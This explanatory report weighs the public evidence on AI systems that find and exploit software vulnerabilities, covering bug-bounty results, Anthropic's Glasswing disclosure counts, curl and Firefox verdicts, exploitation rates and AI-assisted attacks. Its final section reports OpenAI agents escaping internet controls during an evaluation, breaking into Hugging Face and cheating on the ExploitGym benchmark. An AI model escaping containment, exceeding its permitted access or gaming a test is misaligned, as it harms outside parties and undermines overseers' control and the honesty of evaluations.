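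Another HackerOne ranking, the 90-day leaderboard, multiplies a hacker's reputation by their percentiles for Signal and Impact. Someone in the 40th percentile for Impact would need twice the reputation of an equally accurate hacker in the 80th percentile to get the same score. This formula gives a high-volume system less of an advantage.

XBOW soon stopped competing for the top spot. In *XBOW on HackerOne*, Waisman (2025) wrote that the company had decisively answered whether an autonomous hacker could match a human one. He wrote that it would now focus on testing customers' software before release and use HackerOne mainly to try out experimental features.

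Others had entered the field by then. In *What We've Learned from 5 Months of Hackbot Activity*, Prins mentions FUZZ-E, an AI assistant that hacks alongside a person, and a free framework from Alias Robotics for building hackbots. SiliconANGLE reported that Bugcrowd launched its own testing agent in July 2026.

AI has since become a normal part of human bug hunting. In a HackerOne survey reported in *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO* (Zorz, 2026), 85% of researchers said they were actively building their AI skills, and 68% said AI had pushed them towards more complex bugs with higher bounties. Kara Sprague, HackerOne's chief executive, expects it to become harder to earn money from routine findings. Even so, total bounty payouts rose 26% in the first half of 2026 compared with a year earlier.

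Testing websites without their source code also remains difficult for many models. BB Arena's *Which AI models can find and prove real vulnerabilities?* (2026) tests agents on 100 private web-hacking tasks, each with four stages to complete. In late November, Claude Opus 5 led the published ranking with 22 tasks completed, followed by Grok 4.6 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with 21 each. BB Arena sells training environments to AI developers, so it benefits from a test that shows models have much room to improve. The tasks also differ from XBOW's, so a score of 22% on one set doesn't contradict 85% on the other.

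### Floods of reports

The same technology let people with little skill submit convincing but false reports. Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder, was one of the first maintainers to complain loudly about this "AI slop", as he called it. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, he writes that curl's bug bounty programme had led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and paid out more than $100,000 since 2019. In earlier years more than 15% of reports turned out to be vulnerabilities, but in 2025 the share fell below 5%.

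Each report took three or four members of curl's security team at least half an hour, and sometimes up to three hours. At a minimum of 1.5 hours of combined work per report, the team would spend about 10 hours for every real vulnerability if 15% of reports were confirmed, and 30 hours if 5% were. Most of the team worked on curl part-time, and some might have only three hours a week for it.

HackerOne's reputation penalties didn't help, because a banned or low-scoring user could open a new account. Curl stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026. It also left HackerOne for GitHub, but returned in March because GitHub's reporting tools lacked features it needed.

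Stenberg suspected that the money was a large part of the problem. The money can't be the whole explanation, since other open-source projects that paid bounties, including Ruby and Rails, saw no meaningful rise in reports over the same year. By April, curl was receiving reports at about twice the 2025 rate, but daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos* puts the confirmed share back at 15–16%. AI tools had also improved, so it is hard to say how much of the recovery came from ending the rewards.

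Markovic (2026), in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*, reports that Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities in its open-source bounty programme on October 1, 2026, after a surge of automated submissions, most of them invalid. GitHub had split its bounty into public and private schemes in July, according to Hale (2026), in *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*. The Node.js project now asks reporters on HackerOne for a minimum Signal score, with a limited allowance for newcomers.

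Accurate reports can overwhelm a project too. Curl was receiving about ten a day in October 2026. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) announced that people should now report low- and medium-severity flaws publicly on GitHub. If someone sends one to HackerOne instead, curl closes it as informative. A real medium-severity flaw that would have earned its finder at least 7 points in 2025 now earns none and lowers the finder's acceptance rate. An AI system's record on HackerOne in 2027 could therefore look worse than XBOW's even if the system were better at finding flaws.

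## Credited vulnerabilities: what the public counts show

Outside the bug bounty platforms, most public evidence about what AI systems find comes from the credits in CVE records and the totals that developers publish about their own models. In November 2026, someone asking how much Anthropic's search of open-source software had achieved could have found five real counts, each of something different: 217, 442, 629, 5,087 and 37,966.

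### Big Sleep and SQLite

In early October 2024, an AI agent called Big Sleep found a memory error in SQLite, a widely used open-source database program. Google's security research team, Project Zero, and its AI laboratory, DeepMind, had built the agent together. Google Project Zero (2024) believed that no AI agent had publicly found a new, exploitable memory error in widely used software before. Team Atlanta, which later won DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, had found a less serious flaw in SQLite earlier that year.

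The researchers gave Big Sleep recent changes to SQLite's code, along with the programmers' notes, and asked it to look for related problems that the changes hadn't fixed. Starting from one of these changes, the agent wrote test inputs, ran them in a debugger and revised them until the program crashed. The flaw it found was only loosely related to the change, so the agent did more than spot a copy of an old mistake. But its task was much narrower than searching a whole program with no hint.

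SQLite's developers fixed the flaw the same day, before it reached an official release, so it never affected users. The usual fuzzing set-ups had missed it, partly because one of them left out the faulty component. The researchers then tried to rediscover the flaw with a fuzzer, but it found nothing in 150 hours of processor time. They still thought a fuzzer tailored to its target would probably be at least as good as Big Sleep at finding vulnerabilities. They did not report how many code changes the agent had examined without finding anything.

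### Who gets the credit

The obvious way to count an AI system's discoveries is to search the CVE catalogue for its developer's name. VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, did this in April 2026 and found 75 records that named Anthropic. Of these, 35 concerned flaws in Anthropic's own tools or in products connected to them, and the other 40 credited people who worked at Anthropic or with it.

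Of those 40 records, 28 were for Firefox, and each credited the same seven people "using Claude from Anthropic". The phrase could describe a model that worked alone or one that helped an expert, and it doesn't identify the version of Claude. Other records credited the Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini, or Calif.io, an outside security firm working with Claude and Anthropic. The OpenSSL record named one researcher from Anthropic and two from AISLE, which has its own AI tool for finding flaws. If both companies count that flaw, adding their totals counts it twice.

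VulnCheck notes that these credits aren't standardised, because each organisation that issues CVEs fills in the field in its own way. Counting them is also error-prone. VulnCheck reports ten collaborations with Calif.io, but its own list shows nine, because one of the flaws it includes is credited to Carlini. VulnCheck could link only one of the 40 vulnerabilities to Project Glasswing by name.

The number of CVEs also depends on how a software maker records its bugs. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains that Mozilla groups bugs found by its own staff under shared CVEs. Three of these covered 316 bugs in Firefox 150. Mozilla gave three other flaws, which Anthropic had reported, a CVE each. A simple count would therefore add three CVEs for the 316 bugs and three for the flaws Anthropic reported. Some other browser makers issue no CVEs for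 flaws they find themselves.

Counting the CVEs on Anthropic's public list slightly overstates the number of flaws, because at least four findings have two CVEs each.

### From 37,966 candidates to 629 patches

Anthropic (2026) publishes its own totals on a dashboard that tracks the flaws its models find in open-source software. The totals combine findings from Mythos Preview, similar models and other Claude models, so they aren't a count for Mythos Preview alone.

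| Stage | Count on November 2, 2026 | What the count establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 | Claude produced a crash or suspected a flaw |
| Reviewed | 6,376 | An outside security firm checked the candidate |
| Valid | 6,009 | The firm judged the bug to be real |
| Reported | 5,087 | Anthropic sent the maintainers a report |
| Acknowledged | 3,635 | The maintainers replied |
| Patched | 629 | The maintainers released a fix after the report |
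| Identifiers | 230 CVEs and 503 GHSAs | Someone issued a vulnerability record |

Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any "distinct crash or vulnerability hypothesis". The count of 37,966 therefore measures how much the models produced. Nobody outside Anthropic had checked most of these candidates.

Six security firms working with Anthropic try to reproduce each issue, judge whether it is a real bug, rate its severity and write the report for the maintainers. They judged 94.2% of the candidates they reviewed to be real, but they had reviewed only about 17% of the total. The share of real bugs among all 37,966 candidates could therefore be anywhere from 16%, if every unreviewed candidate were false, to 99%, if every one were real. The 94.2% rate may not hold for the unreviewed candidates, because the reviewed ones aren't a random sample. Anthropic gives priority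 to those that look most serious.

Besides new vulnerabilities, the 94.2% also includes real bugs that someone had already reported and "won't fix" findings. The latter are real bugs that the maintainers are unlikely to address, perhaps because no attacker could normally reach the faulty code. Anthropic counts these bugs because the firms judge them before the maintainers have seen the report. The rate is a reasonable measure of how rarely Claude reports a bug that doesn't exist, but not of how many new, useful flaws an attacker with the same model would have.

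Some of the 5,087 reports are not among the 6,009 valid findings. Outside reviewers checked only 1,862 of the reports, and Anthropic sent the other 3,225 directly to maintainers, some of whom had asked for unreviewed findings. Those 3,225, or 63% of the reports, may include false alarms. More than 4,000 of the findings judged valid are not among the 1,862 reviewed reports. Anthropic says it has confirmed many bugs that it hasn't had the capacity to report, but some of the 4,000 are presumably bugs that maintainers already knew about, so it didn't need to report them.

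An acknowledgement is weak evidence that a maintainer agreed with a report, since a reply rejecting the report also counts as an acknowledgement. The dashboard does not count rejections, so it cannot show how often maintainers agree with the reviewing firms.

A patch is stronger evidence because maintainers have no reason to change sound code for Anthropic's benefit. Anthropic also calls patches a more reliable indicator of impact than its true positives. But maintainers patch ordinary bugs too, so a patch doesn't prove that the flaw was a security risk.

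A missing patch doesn't prove that a report was wrong. In *Project Glasswing: An initial update*, Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches in May. Many reports were still within the 90 days that maintainers normally get before publication, some maintainers fixed flaws without announcing it, and others were overloaded. A few had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Anthropic also said that serious flaws took two weeks on average to patch. That average can't include flaws still waiting for a patch, so it makes the process look faster than it is.

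In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) complained that maintainers had patched almost none of the flaws, that there was "something fishy about the data", and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without details. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, quoted the totals for May 22, when maintainers had patched 97 of 1,596 reported flaws, or 6%. By November the share had doubled to 12%. The increase fits Anthropic's explanation that patches lag behind reports, but seven in eight reported flaws still had no known patch.

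The 733 identifiers outnumber the 629 patches because a flaw can receive an identifier before anyone fixes it, and because one finding may have both a CVE and a GHSA. The number of separate findings with an identifier could be from roughly 500 to 733. The rise from 88 identifiers in May to 733 in November exaggerates the growth because Anthropic changed what it counts. In May it reported that 88 of the 97 patched flaws had an identifier, whereas the November figure covers every finding, patched or not.

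Anthropic publicly lists about 95 of the 230 CVEs, and the rest are still secret or awaiting publication. The encryption library wolfSSL, the remote-desktop program FreeRDP and the office suite LibreOffice account for 37 of those 95. The public flaws are thus a small and lopsided sample of what the models found, and we can infer little from them about the average candidate.

### VulnCheck's count

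VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is the most detailed outside critique of these figures. Its author, Patrick Garrity, had tracked 442 CVEs attributable to Anthropic, about 0.5% of all CVEs published so far that year. He counted 217 findings marked as fixed in Anthropic's ledger, a public list of findings the company has reported or plans to report. He called 217 fixes from 37,966 findings "a staggering failure".

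*Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) gave a wider audience the ledger's figure of 217 as the number of vulnerabilities fixed. But the dashboard, updated on the same day as the ledger, shows 629, probably because fixes appear later in the ledger. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) had earlier matched the 202 fixes then in the ledger to 113 projects. Anthropic names a finding's project only after the secrecy period ends, so all 202 must have been public. If the ledger marks only public findings as fixed, it omits patches for flaws that are still secret.

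The trend also depends on which count is used. VulnCheck reports 15 additional fixes between September and November, while the dashboard's count of patched flaws rose by 208, from 421 to 629.

Most of the ledger's 7,349 entries don't yet identify the project or the type of bug, although VulnCheck describes them as findings that Anthropic has made public. An entry starts as a cryptographic fingerprint and a date, and Anthropic adds those details only when the secrecy period ends. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) checked the critique against Anthropic's figures and concluded that part of it holds up and part rests on a misreading.

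The clearest misreading concerns duplicates, which Anthropic defines in the ledger as findings that turned out to be the same bug as another of its own findings. VulnCheck counted about 1,650 of them and took them as a sign that other people were finding and fixing the flaws while Anthropic's reports waited. Anthropic marks findings that repeat a known issue as withdrawn, and that category had only 419 entries in total, including retracted findings and entries replaced after an edit. VulnCheck's worry is better supported by the 18 flaws Garrity found in the ledger that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

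Duplicates make up more than a fifth of the ledger, although Anthropic describes its candidates as distinct. If the same share of all 37,966 candidates were duplicates, fewer than 30,000 would be distinct. Some duplicates also reached maintainers. Anthropic's count of reported findings fell between October and November because the company stopped counting many that duplicated its other findings and some that it had withdrawn.

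VulnCheck also finds it odd that the true positive rate rose from 90.8% to 94.2% while duplicates and withdrawals accumulated. This can happen because, under the definitions, a duplicate finding can still be a real bug. But VulnCheck is right that feedback seems to be missing, because the rate doesn't fall when a maintainer declines to treat a bug as a vulnerability.

VulnCheck's 442 CVEs are a more complete count of public credit than Anthropic's 230. Garrity searched CVE records, GitHub advisories, the ledger and changes to the Linux kernel, and he read some advisories by hand. His April list included the 28 Firefox flaws, none of which are among the CVEs on Anthropic's dashboard. Mozilla published those 28 before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so the 442 CVEs reflect the work of several models.

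The 0.5% share is weak evidence of how capable the models are. It is about one in 211 CVEs worldwide, which is a lot for one finder, and it counts trivial and disastrous flaws equally. VulnCheck's other measure, that attackers had exploited only two of the 442, is more direct evidence of danger, but it depends on what attackers do as well as on the flaws.

All these totals also leave out flaws that companies find in their own products with Mythos Preview. Cornelißen notes that firms such as Microsoft and Cisco can fix these quietly, so they don't appear in the ledger. Anthropic said in May that about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in a month. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. If those figures are right, the public count left out most of the serious flaws found by then, but outsiders can't check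 the figures.

VulnCheck sells products that help customers decide which vulnerabilities to fix first, so it benefits if people believe most new flaws can wait. Anthropic, which sells AI models, benefits if people believe those models find flaws that matter. The definitions and the published records are more useful here than either company's headline.

The figures support VulnCheck's broader point about the backlog. In May, Anthropic had 23,019 candidates and had reported 1,596 of them, leaving about 21,400 unreported. By November, about 32,900 were unreported. In *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, Garrity estimated in June that clearing the list at the pace of the first two months would take about 2.4 years. Anthropic agrees that human review is the bottleneck. The small number of fixes is therefore fairly strong evidence that people can't handle the findings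 as fast as the models produce them, but weak evidence that the models are bad at finding flaws.

### Two verdicts from curl

Maintainers know their software better than a reviewing firm does, and they decide what counts as a vulnerability in it. Daniel Stenberg's curl project has published its verdicts on two batches of findings from Anthropic's models.

The first came in May 2026. Stenberg had accepted an offer of access to Mythos Preview, but after weeks of delay someone else ran the scan and sent him the report. The scan covered about 178,000 lines of code, and the report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026), in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, writes that curl's security team spent several hours reviewing them and accepted one as a vulnerability, which it rated low severity. Another was an ordinary bug, and three were false alarms about behaviour already described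 in curl's documentation. The report also described about twenty ordinary bugs, with hardly any false positives.

Stenberg concluded that the hype around Mythos had been "primarily marketing". Other AI tools had led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months, including probably a dozen or more CVEs. He saw no evidence that Mythos was much better than those tools. He also pointed out that there had been more bugs, and easier ones, for the earlier tools to find, and that Mythos might do better on other software.

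According to SecurityWeek, experts disagreed about whether the result was due more to Mythos or to curl, which is unusually well tested. Both probably contributed. The scan found no memory errors, which is plausible for such heavily checked code. But curl still had vulnerabilities, since new reports of suspected problems arrived while Stenberg was drafting his post. A single scan by a third party also can't show what the model would have found with more runs or with guidance from someone who knew the code.

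The second batch came from OSS Scanner, a free service for important open-source projects. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) presents it as a response to the shortage of human reviewers. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) explains that participating projects receive findings without human review, unlike those that pass through the outside firms. Curl joined in late October and received 45 claimed vulnerabilities on November 5.

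| Curl's verdict | Mythos scan, May | OSS Scanner, November |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 1 | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 1 | 36 |
| Not a bug, or wrong | 3 | 4 |
| Total claimed | 5 | 45 |

Three of the last four findings in November weren't bugs. The fourth had the problem backwards, and its proposed fix would have created the vulnerability it was meant to remove. These results replace the partial tally in VulnCheck's critique, which dates from when curl was still assessing the reports.

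Curl accepted 5 of the 45 claims (11%) as vulnerabilities, but 41 (91%) identified a real problem. This largely explains how Anthropic can report a 94.2% true positive rate while maintainers complain. Many of the 36 ordinary bugs would probably count as true positives under Anthropic's definition, which includes real bugs outside a project's threat model. The result also suggests that the unreviewed candidates aren't mostly imaginary, although results from one well-run project can't be generalized to all 680.

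In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg says the reports are high quality but "way too eager" to call problems vulnerabilities. Ordinary bugs made up 80% of the reports, compared with about 43% of the vulnerability reports curl had received earlier in the year. Many of the problems were theoretical ones that no user had ever run into.

The acceptance rate is low partly because curl has become stricter about what it counts as a low-severity vulnerability. The rate is also closer to normal than it looks. At April's confirmation rate of 15–16%, 45 reports would have produced about seven vulnerabilities, and a shortfall of two could easily be chance.

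The scanner rated 44 of the 45 flaws low severity and one medium, and curl lowered the medium rating. Stenberg doesn't think Anthropic discloses which model the service uses, so the result isn't a clean test of Mythos. Together, the two scans led to six of the roughly 80 vulnerabilities curl had confirmed in 2026. Other people may have used Claude to find some of the rest, since many researchers now use AI and the project doesn't know which models they use.

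### Firefox

The Firefox counts are much more favourable to Mythos Preview. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. It attributed the 423 as follows:

| How Mozilla learned of the bug | Fixes in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, fixed in Firefox 150 | 271 |
| Reports from outside Mozilla | 41 |
| Other internal discoveries | 111 |

Mythos Preview also found about a third of the 111 bugs, but Mozilla fixed those in other releases. Other AI models found another third, and methods such as fuzzing found the rest. Mythos Preview therefore found about 308 of the 423 bugs, or 73%.

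This is some of the best public evidence that the model can find flaws in heavily tested software. Mozilla judged the findings and also had to fix them, and more than 100 people contributed code to the work. Some bugs had been in Firefox for 15 or 20 years, despite extensive fuzzing. Mozilla published a dozen of the bug reports early so that others could examine them, though it described its selection as somewhat arbitrary.

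The figures don't isolate the model's contribution, however. Anthropic emphasises that Mozilla found over ten times as many vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 as it had in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6, but Mozilla credits the increase to better harnesses as well as better models. After receiving Anthropic's first reports in February, Mozilla's engineers built their own system to search many files in parallel, test each suspected bug by running code, and remove duplicates. They found an "impressive amount" of unknown vulnerabilities with Opus 4.6 before switching models.

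Even without the bugs from Mythos Preview, April would have had about 115 fixes, four or five times the usual monthly number in 2025. Other models, outside researchers and extra effort had evidently raised the total too. The sudden rise also partly reflects old bugs that had built up over the years, so no one should expect 423 fixes every month.

Several differences may explain why the model did so much better on Firefox than on curl. Firefox is a far larger program, and Mozilla's engineers tuned the search to their code and ran it many times. Curl got one scan from an outsider, after other AI tools had already searched its 176,000 lines. The two projects also define vulnerabilities differently. Mozilla treats certain memory errors as serious vulnerabilities without proving that anyone could exploit them, while curl is increasingly strict about flaws that seem unlikely to matter.

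### Disagreement over severity

Anthropic's announcements emphasise high- and critical-severity flaws, so it matters who assigns the ratings. Claude rates each finding first. An outside firm rates the ones it reviews, and the maintainers may later give their own rating, usually when they publish an advisory.

In the first figures, experts agreed exactly with Mythos Preview's severity rating on 89% of 198 reports, but a larger sample in May was less encouraging. Anthropic reported on 1,752 findings that the model had rated high or critical, and outside firms had checked nearly all of them. The reviewers judged 1,587 (90.6%) to be real but only 1,094 (62.4%) to be high or critical, so 28% were real bugs that the model had overrated.

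Maintainers have been stricter still. In September, Garrity compared findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers gave only 51.3% those ratings, so they can have upheld at most 56% of Claude's high and critical ratings. The sample is small and leaves out any flaws that maintainers rejected altogether. The maintainers may also have been wrong in some cases. They know their code best, but a severe rating means urgent work for them and bad publicity for their software.

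The ledger doesn't help settle such disputes because it lists each rating without the reasoning behind it. Many organisations use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which calculates a score from 0 to 10 using factors such as whether an attacker needs a password. Garrity complains that Anthropic doesn't publish these factors, so nobody can see why Claude and a maintainer disagreed, or whether they were using the same scale.

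Some disagreements about severity are largely about what "critical" means. In 2025 Big Sleep found another SQLite flaw, which Google called critical. The Hacker News (2025) gives its CVSS score as 7.2, which is high but below the 9.0 needed for critical. Google was concerned because attackers already knew about the flaw and might soon use it, which affects how urgent a fix is but not how much damage the flaw could do. Mozilla similarly reserves "critical" for flaws that are already public or that attackers are known to be exploiting, and makes no technical distinction between its top two ratings.

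Mozilla credited Mythos Preview with finding 271 Firefox 150 bugs, of which it rated 180 high, 80 moderate and 11 low. A high rating means that ordinary behaviour, such as visiting a web page, could trigger the bug. Mozilla usually bases this rating on how the program crashes and doesn't build an exploit to check. This avoids dismissing a dangerous bug by mistake and leaves engineers more time for repairs, but it means that some of the 180 may be impossible to exploit.

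Firefox confines the code that handles web pages to a sandbox, so an attacker usually has to combine several exploitable flaws to take over the browser. A flaw can have a high CVSS score even if it isn't enough on its own. Half of the 28 Firefox flaws on VulnCheck's April list score 9.8 out of 10, yet Opus 4.6 could hardly ever turn the Firefox flaws it had found into working exploits.

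## Exploitation by attackers and break-ins during tests

Severity ratings predict what an attacker could do with a flaw, and intrusions help check those predictions. Intrusions also show what criminals using AI tools, and in a few cases AI models that no attacker was directing, have achieved against systems that were not set up as tests.

### How often attackers exploit AI-found flaws

VulnCheck catalogues flaws with evidence of real attacks. Some of the evidence comes from decoys, vulnerable computers that the company puts online and watches. By November 9, 2026, VulnCheck had found evidence of attacks on two of the 442 CVEs credited to Anthropic, or 0.45%.

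*State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026), an earlier count that covered more than Anthropic, combined Garrity's own list of flaws found with AI with a similar list from the Berkeley Vulnerability Research Initiative. Attackers had exploited 14 of the 1,061 flaws on the combined list (1.3%), compared with about 1.4% of vulnerabilities in general. With only 14 cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.7% to 2.2%, so the exploitation rate for AI-found flaws could be anywhere from about half to one and a half times the general rate.

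If each of Anthropic's 442 flaws had an independent 1.4% chance of exploitation, attackers would have exploited about six of them (442 × 0.014 = 6.2). The chance of two or fewer is the sum of the chances of none, one and two:

0.2% + 1.2% + 3.9% ≈ 5%

Two is therefore a low result, but not an extraordinary one. The 1.4% is also a poor standard for new flaws, because many of the flaws it counts had been public for months or years. Garrity divided the 495 flaws added to the catalogue in the first half of 2026 by the number of CVEs published in those six months, which must have been about 35,000. Only about 200 CVEs joined the catalogue within 31 days of publication, or 0.57% of 35,000. An announcement by VulnCheck (2026) gives a third possible rate, 1% for 2025.

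| Comparison rate | Expected among 442 | Chance of two or fewer |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4%: newly exploited flaws of any age, divided by new CVEs | 6.2 | 5% |
| 1%: VulnCheck's figure for 2025 | 4.4 | 18% |
| 0.57%: new CVEs exploited within 31 days | 2.5 | 54% |

The expected figure in the last row is probably too low, because many of the 442 flaws have been public for more than 31 days. Even so, the count gives little reason to think that attackers are less interested in flaws Anthropic found than in those found by others.

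The exploitation rate can fall even while attackers exploit more flaws. The general rate was 2.7% in the second half of 2023 and has since halved because the number of CVEs grew so fast. In the first half of 2026, new CVEs rose 45% on the previous six months, while newly exploited flaws rose 10%. AI tools could push the rate down by adding thousands of flaws to the CVE catalogue.

### What keeps the rate low

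Most of the credited flaws became public because a defender found them and told the people who could fix them. But in 23% of the cases Garrity counted for early 2026, there were signs of exploitation on or before the day the CVE appeared. Attackers rarely get that chance when Anthropic reports a flaw privately and the maintainers patch it before publication. If a criminal uses AI to find a flaw, no CVE record will credit the model, so the rate leaves out the discoveries that would worry people most.

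Many of the flaws are also new. In July, Garrity could link only 126 published CVEs to Anthropic's findings, so most of the 442 had probably been public for less than five months by November, though his two counts may not follow exactly the same rules. Among flaws that attackers exploited, the median time from publication to listing in VulnCheck's catalogue was 80 days in early 2026, so evidence that attackers exploited some of the 442 may still emerge. Some attacks will also have gone unnoticed.

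Attackers also target some kinds of software more than others. Poireault (2026) reports in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* that 163 of the 495 exploited flaws were in content management systems, the software that runs many websites, and another 68 were in devices at the edge of company networks. The flaws publicly credited to Anthropic tend to be in Firefox, an encryption library and an office suite. Criminals may find it harder to make money from a serious flaw in a library than from a simple one in a website plugin.

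For these reasons, a low rate would be likely whether the models had found dangerous flaws or trivial ones, so it provides almost no evidence about their ability. It is better evidence about harm so far. Garrity concludes that the impact has been "real but modest" and that better models currently help defenders more than attackers, because defenders can find and fix flaws first. David Chismon, a chief technology officer at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), expects attackers to benefit more in the short term, since nobody can yet rely on autonomous defences. The two views are compatible if AI is quicker to help software makers find flaws than to help ordinary organisations fend off attacks.

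### Attackers who use AI

The website *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) listed 289 published reports of AI-assisted attacks as of November 17, 2026. Its compilers grade each report by how strong the evidence is that the attackers used AI.

| Grade | Evidence of AI use | Reports |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | A statement by the AI provider, the victim, a government or the main investigator, with evidence such as recovered prompts | 146 |
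| Strong | An inference by a credible security firm or agency, for instance from code that looks AI-written | 110 |
| Suspected | A plausible case with thin or second-hand evidence, or only the attacker's word | 33 |

The collection has 80 reports for 2025 and 177 for 2026 so far. AI carried out part of the attack itself, rather than just assisting a person, in 13 of the 2025 reports and 79 of the 2026 reports. According to the site, these counts cover only what somebody noticed and wrote up. Only 57 of the collection's 289 cases have two or more independent publishers. The collection also includes frauds with cloned voices and faked video calls, which are serious crimes but aren't evidence of a model's skill at hacking.

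The most direct evidence comes from companies that can read what attackers asked their models to do. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude for espionage. OECD's *Chinese State-Sponsored Hackers Use Anthropic's Claude AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2025) lists it as an incident with confirmed breaches. According to Anthropic, the model did 80–90% of the work and people stepped in only at critical decisions. Anthropic's records leave little doubt that the group used Claude. But the percentage doesn't measure how difficult each part of the work was, and the attack may have depended on the few decisions people made. Outsiders also can't check the percentage without the records.

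Investigators who have only the attackers' code must infer where it came from. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) drew on investigations of intrusions, the team's research and Google's Gemini model. In a summary titled *Adversaries Are Industrializing AI Across the Attack Lifecycle*, team member Larsen (2026) says that criminals had used a zero-day exploit that "we believe was developed with the assistance of AI". Google disrupted their plan before they could use the exploit on a large scale.

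Others repeated the claim in stronger terms. OECD's *Google Thwarts First AI-Generated Zero-Day Exploit Attempt* (2026), an AI-written summary, treats the exploit's origin as confirmed and describes an attempt to have AI discover the flaw autonomously. It cites features of the code such as tutorial-like comments, which are decent evidence that a model wrote the exploit but can't show who found the flaw or how much help the model needed.

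Reported breaches are sometimes disputed. OECD's *AI Chatbots Used to Breach Mexican Government Data* (2026) describes a hacker who reportedly stole Mexican government data with Claude's help, but the authorities denied that the breach happened.

One case allows a rough comparison of an attacker's results with and without autonomous AI. OECD's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2026) reports that the attacker's autonomous attempts failed at login barriers, while manual attacks by the same person succeeded and stole data. The comparison covers only one attacker, and the manual attacks may have had easier targets. The attacker also chose DeepSeek's model because other providers' safeguards blocked this kind of use, so the failure is weak evidence about the strongest models.

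Reports from late 2026 describe more success. Switzerland confirmed its first five attacks with AI agents, according to The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026). Four succeeded, including two against operators of critical infrastructure. Victims have more reason to investigate a breach than a failed attempt, so four in five is not a reliable estimate of how often such attacks succeed.

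Several of the reported attacks were fast. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026) reports that Microsoft linked an AI tool to an intrusion at an internet provider in which the attackers compromised three servers within 13 minutes. CyberInsider describes a case, reported by Google, in which criminals took less than six hours to build and launch a large operation to steal login details.

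*UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC has seen a marked increase in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers combine cheap models with ready-made hacking frameworks that were originally written for authorised testers. They reportedly used one of these frameworks to compromise the European Commission in October. The agency says the attackers are relying on familiar weaknesses and that the tools give a typical attacker no new capability. The tools work faster, search more thoroughly and cost little to run, but for now they are noisy and therefore easy to detect.

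This supports the claim in Anthropic's system card that AI could accelerate attacks. It is much weaker evidence that criminals are using AI to find zero-days in well-tested software. An organisation that has not patched an old flaw may be in more danger than before, even from models that would do poorly on ExploitGym.

It is harder to establish how much of the rise in attacks is due to AI. Bengio and colleagues write in the International AI Safety Report 2026 that incident reports and threat intelligence "rarely allow for confident attribution". A provider's logs can prove that an attacker used a model, but not that the attack would have failed or never happened without it. A rise in recorded attacks may also reflect better detection or causes unrelated to AI. Bengio and colleagues judge that AI's contribution to the recent increase in theft of data and login details was limited and probably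 secondary, though they think some of the attackers would have been unlikely to act without AI.

That assessment dates from February 2026, when nobody had reported an AI system carrying out a real attack from start to finish.

### Break-ins during tests

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face systems and parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure without any attacker directing them. OpenAI (2026) states that the models were taking an internal cybersecurity evaluation when they got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. Cyber Daily quotes OpenAI as saying that the models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, and that the company had reduced their tendency to refuse hacking tasks for the test.

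The models were looking for answers to ExploitGym, according to Fortune (2026). Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that about 1,200 agents were involved and that they had found a general way to cheat on the benchmark within four hours. The break-in during this test is strong evidence of skill at exploitation, even though scores from those runs would be worthless as a measure of it.

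Hugging Face published a post-mortem of the breach, and OpenAI published a 37-page report. At OpenAI's request, two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published a 91-page analysis. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of July 7 to 13. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI traced the behaviour that led to the breach to more than two months before the incident, so the public has to rely on OpenAI's account of that earlier period.

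The case leaves much less uncertainty about the models' ability than criminal attacks do. OpenAI was running the models and knew which ones they were, so nobody had to guess from comments in the code whether AI was involved. No human expert picked Hugging Face as a target or rescued the agents when they got stuck. A group of models that couldn't breach a real company by themselves would almost never have produced this result, so it has a very high likelihood ratio in favor of the claim that these models could.

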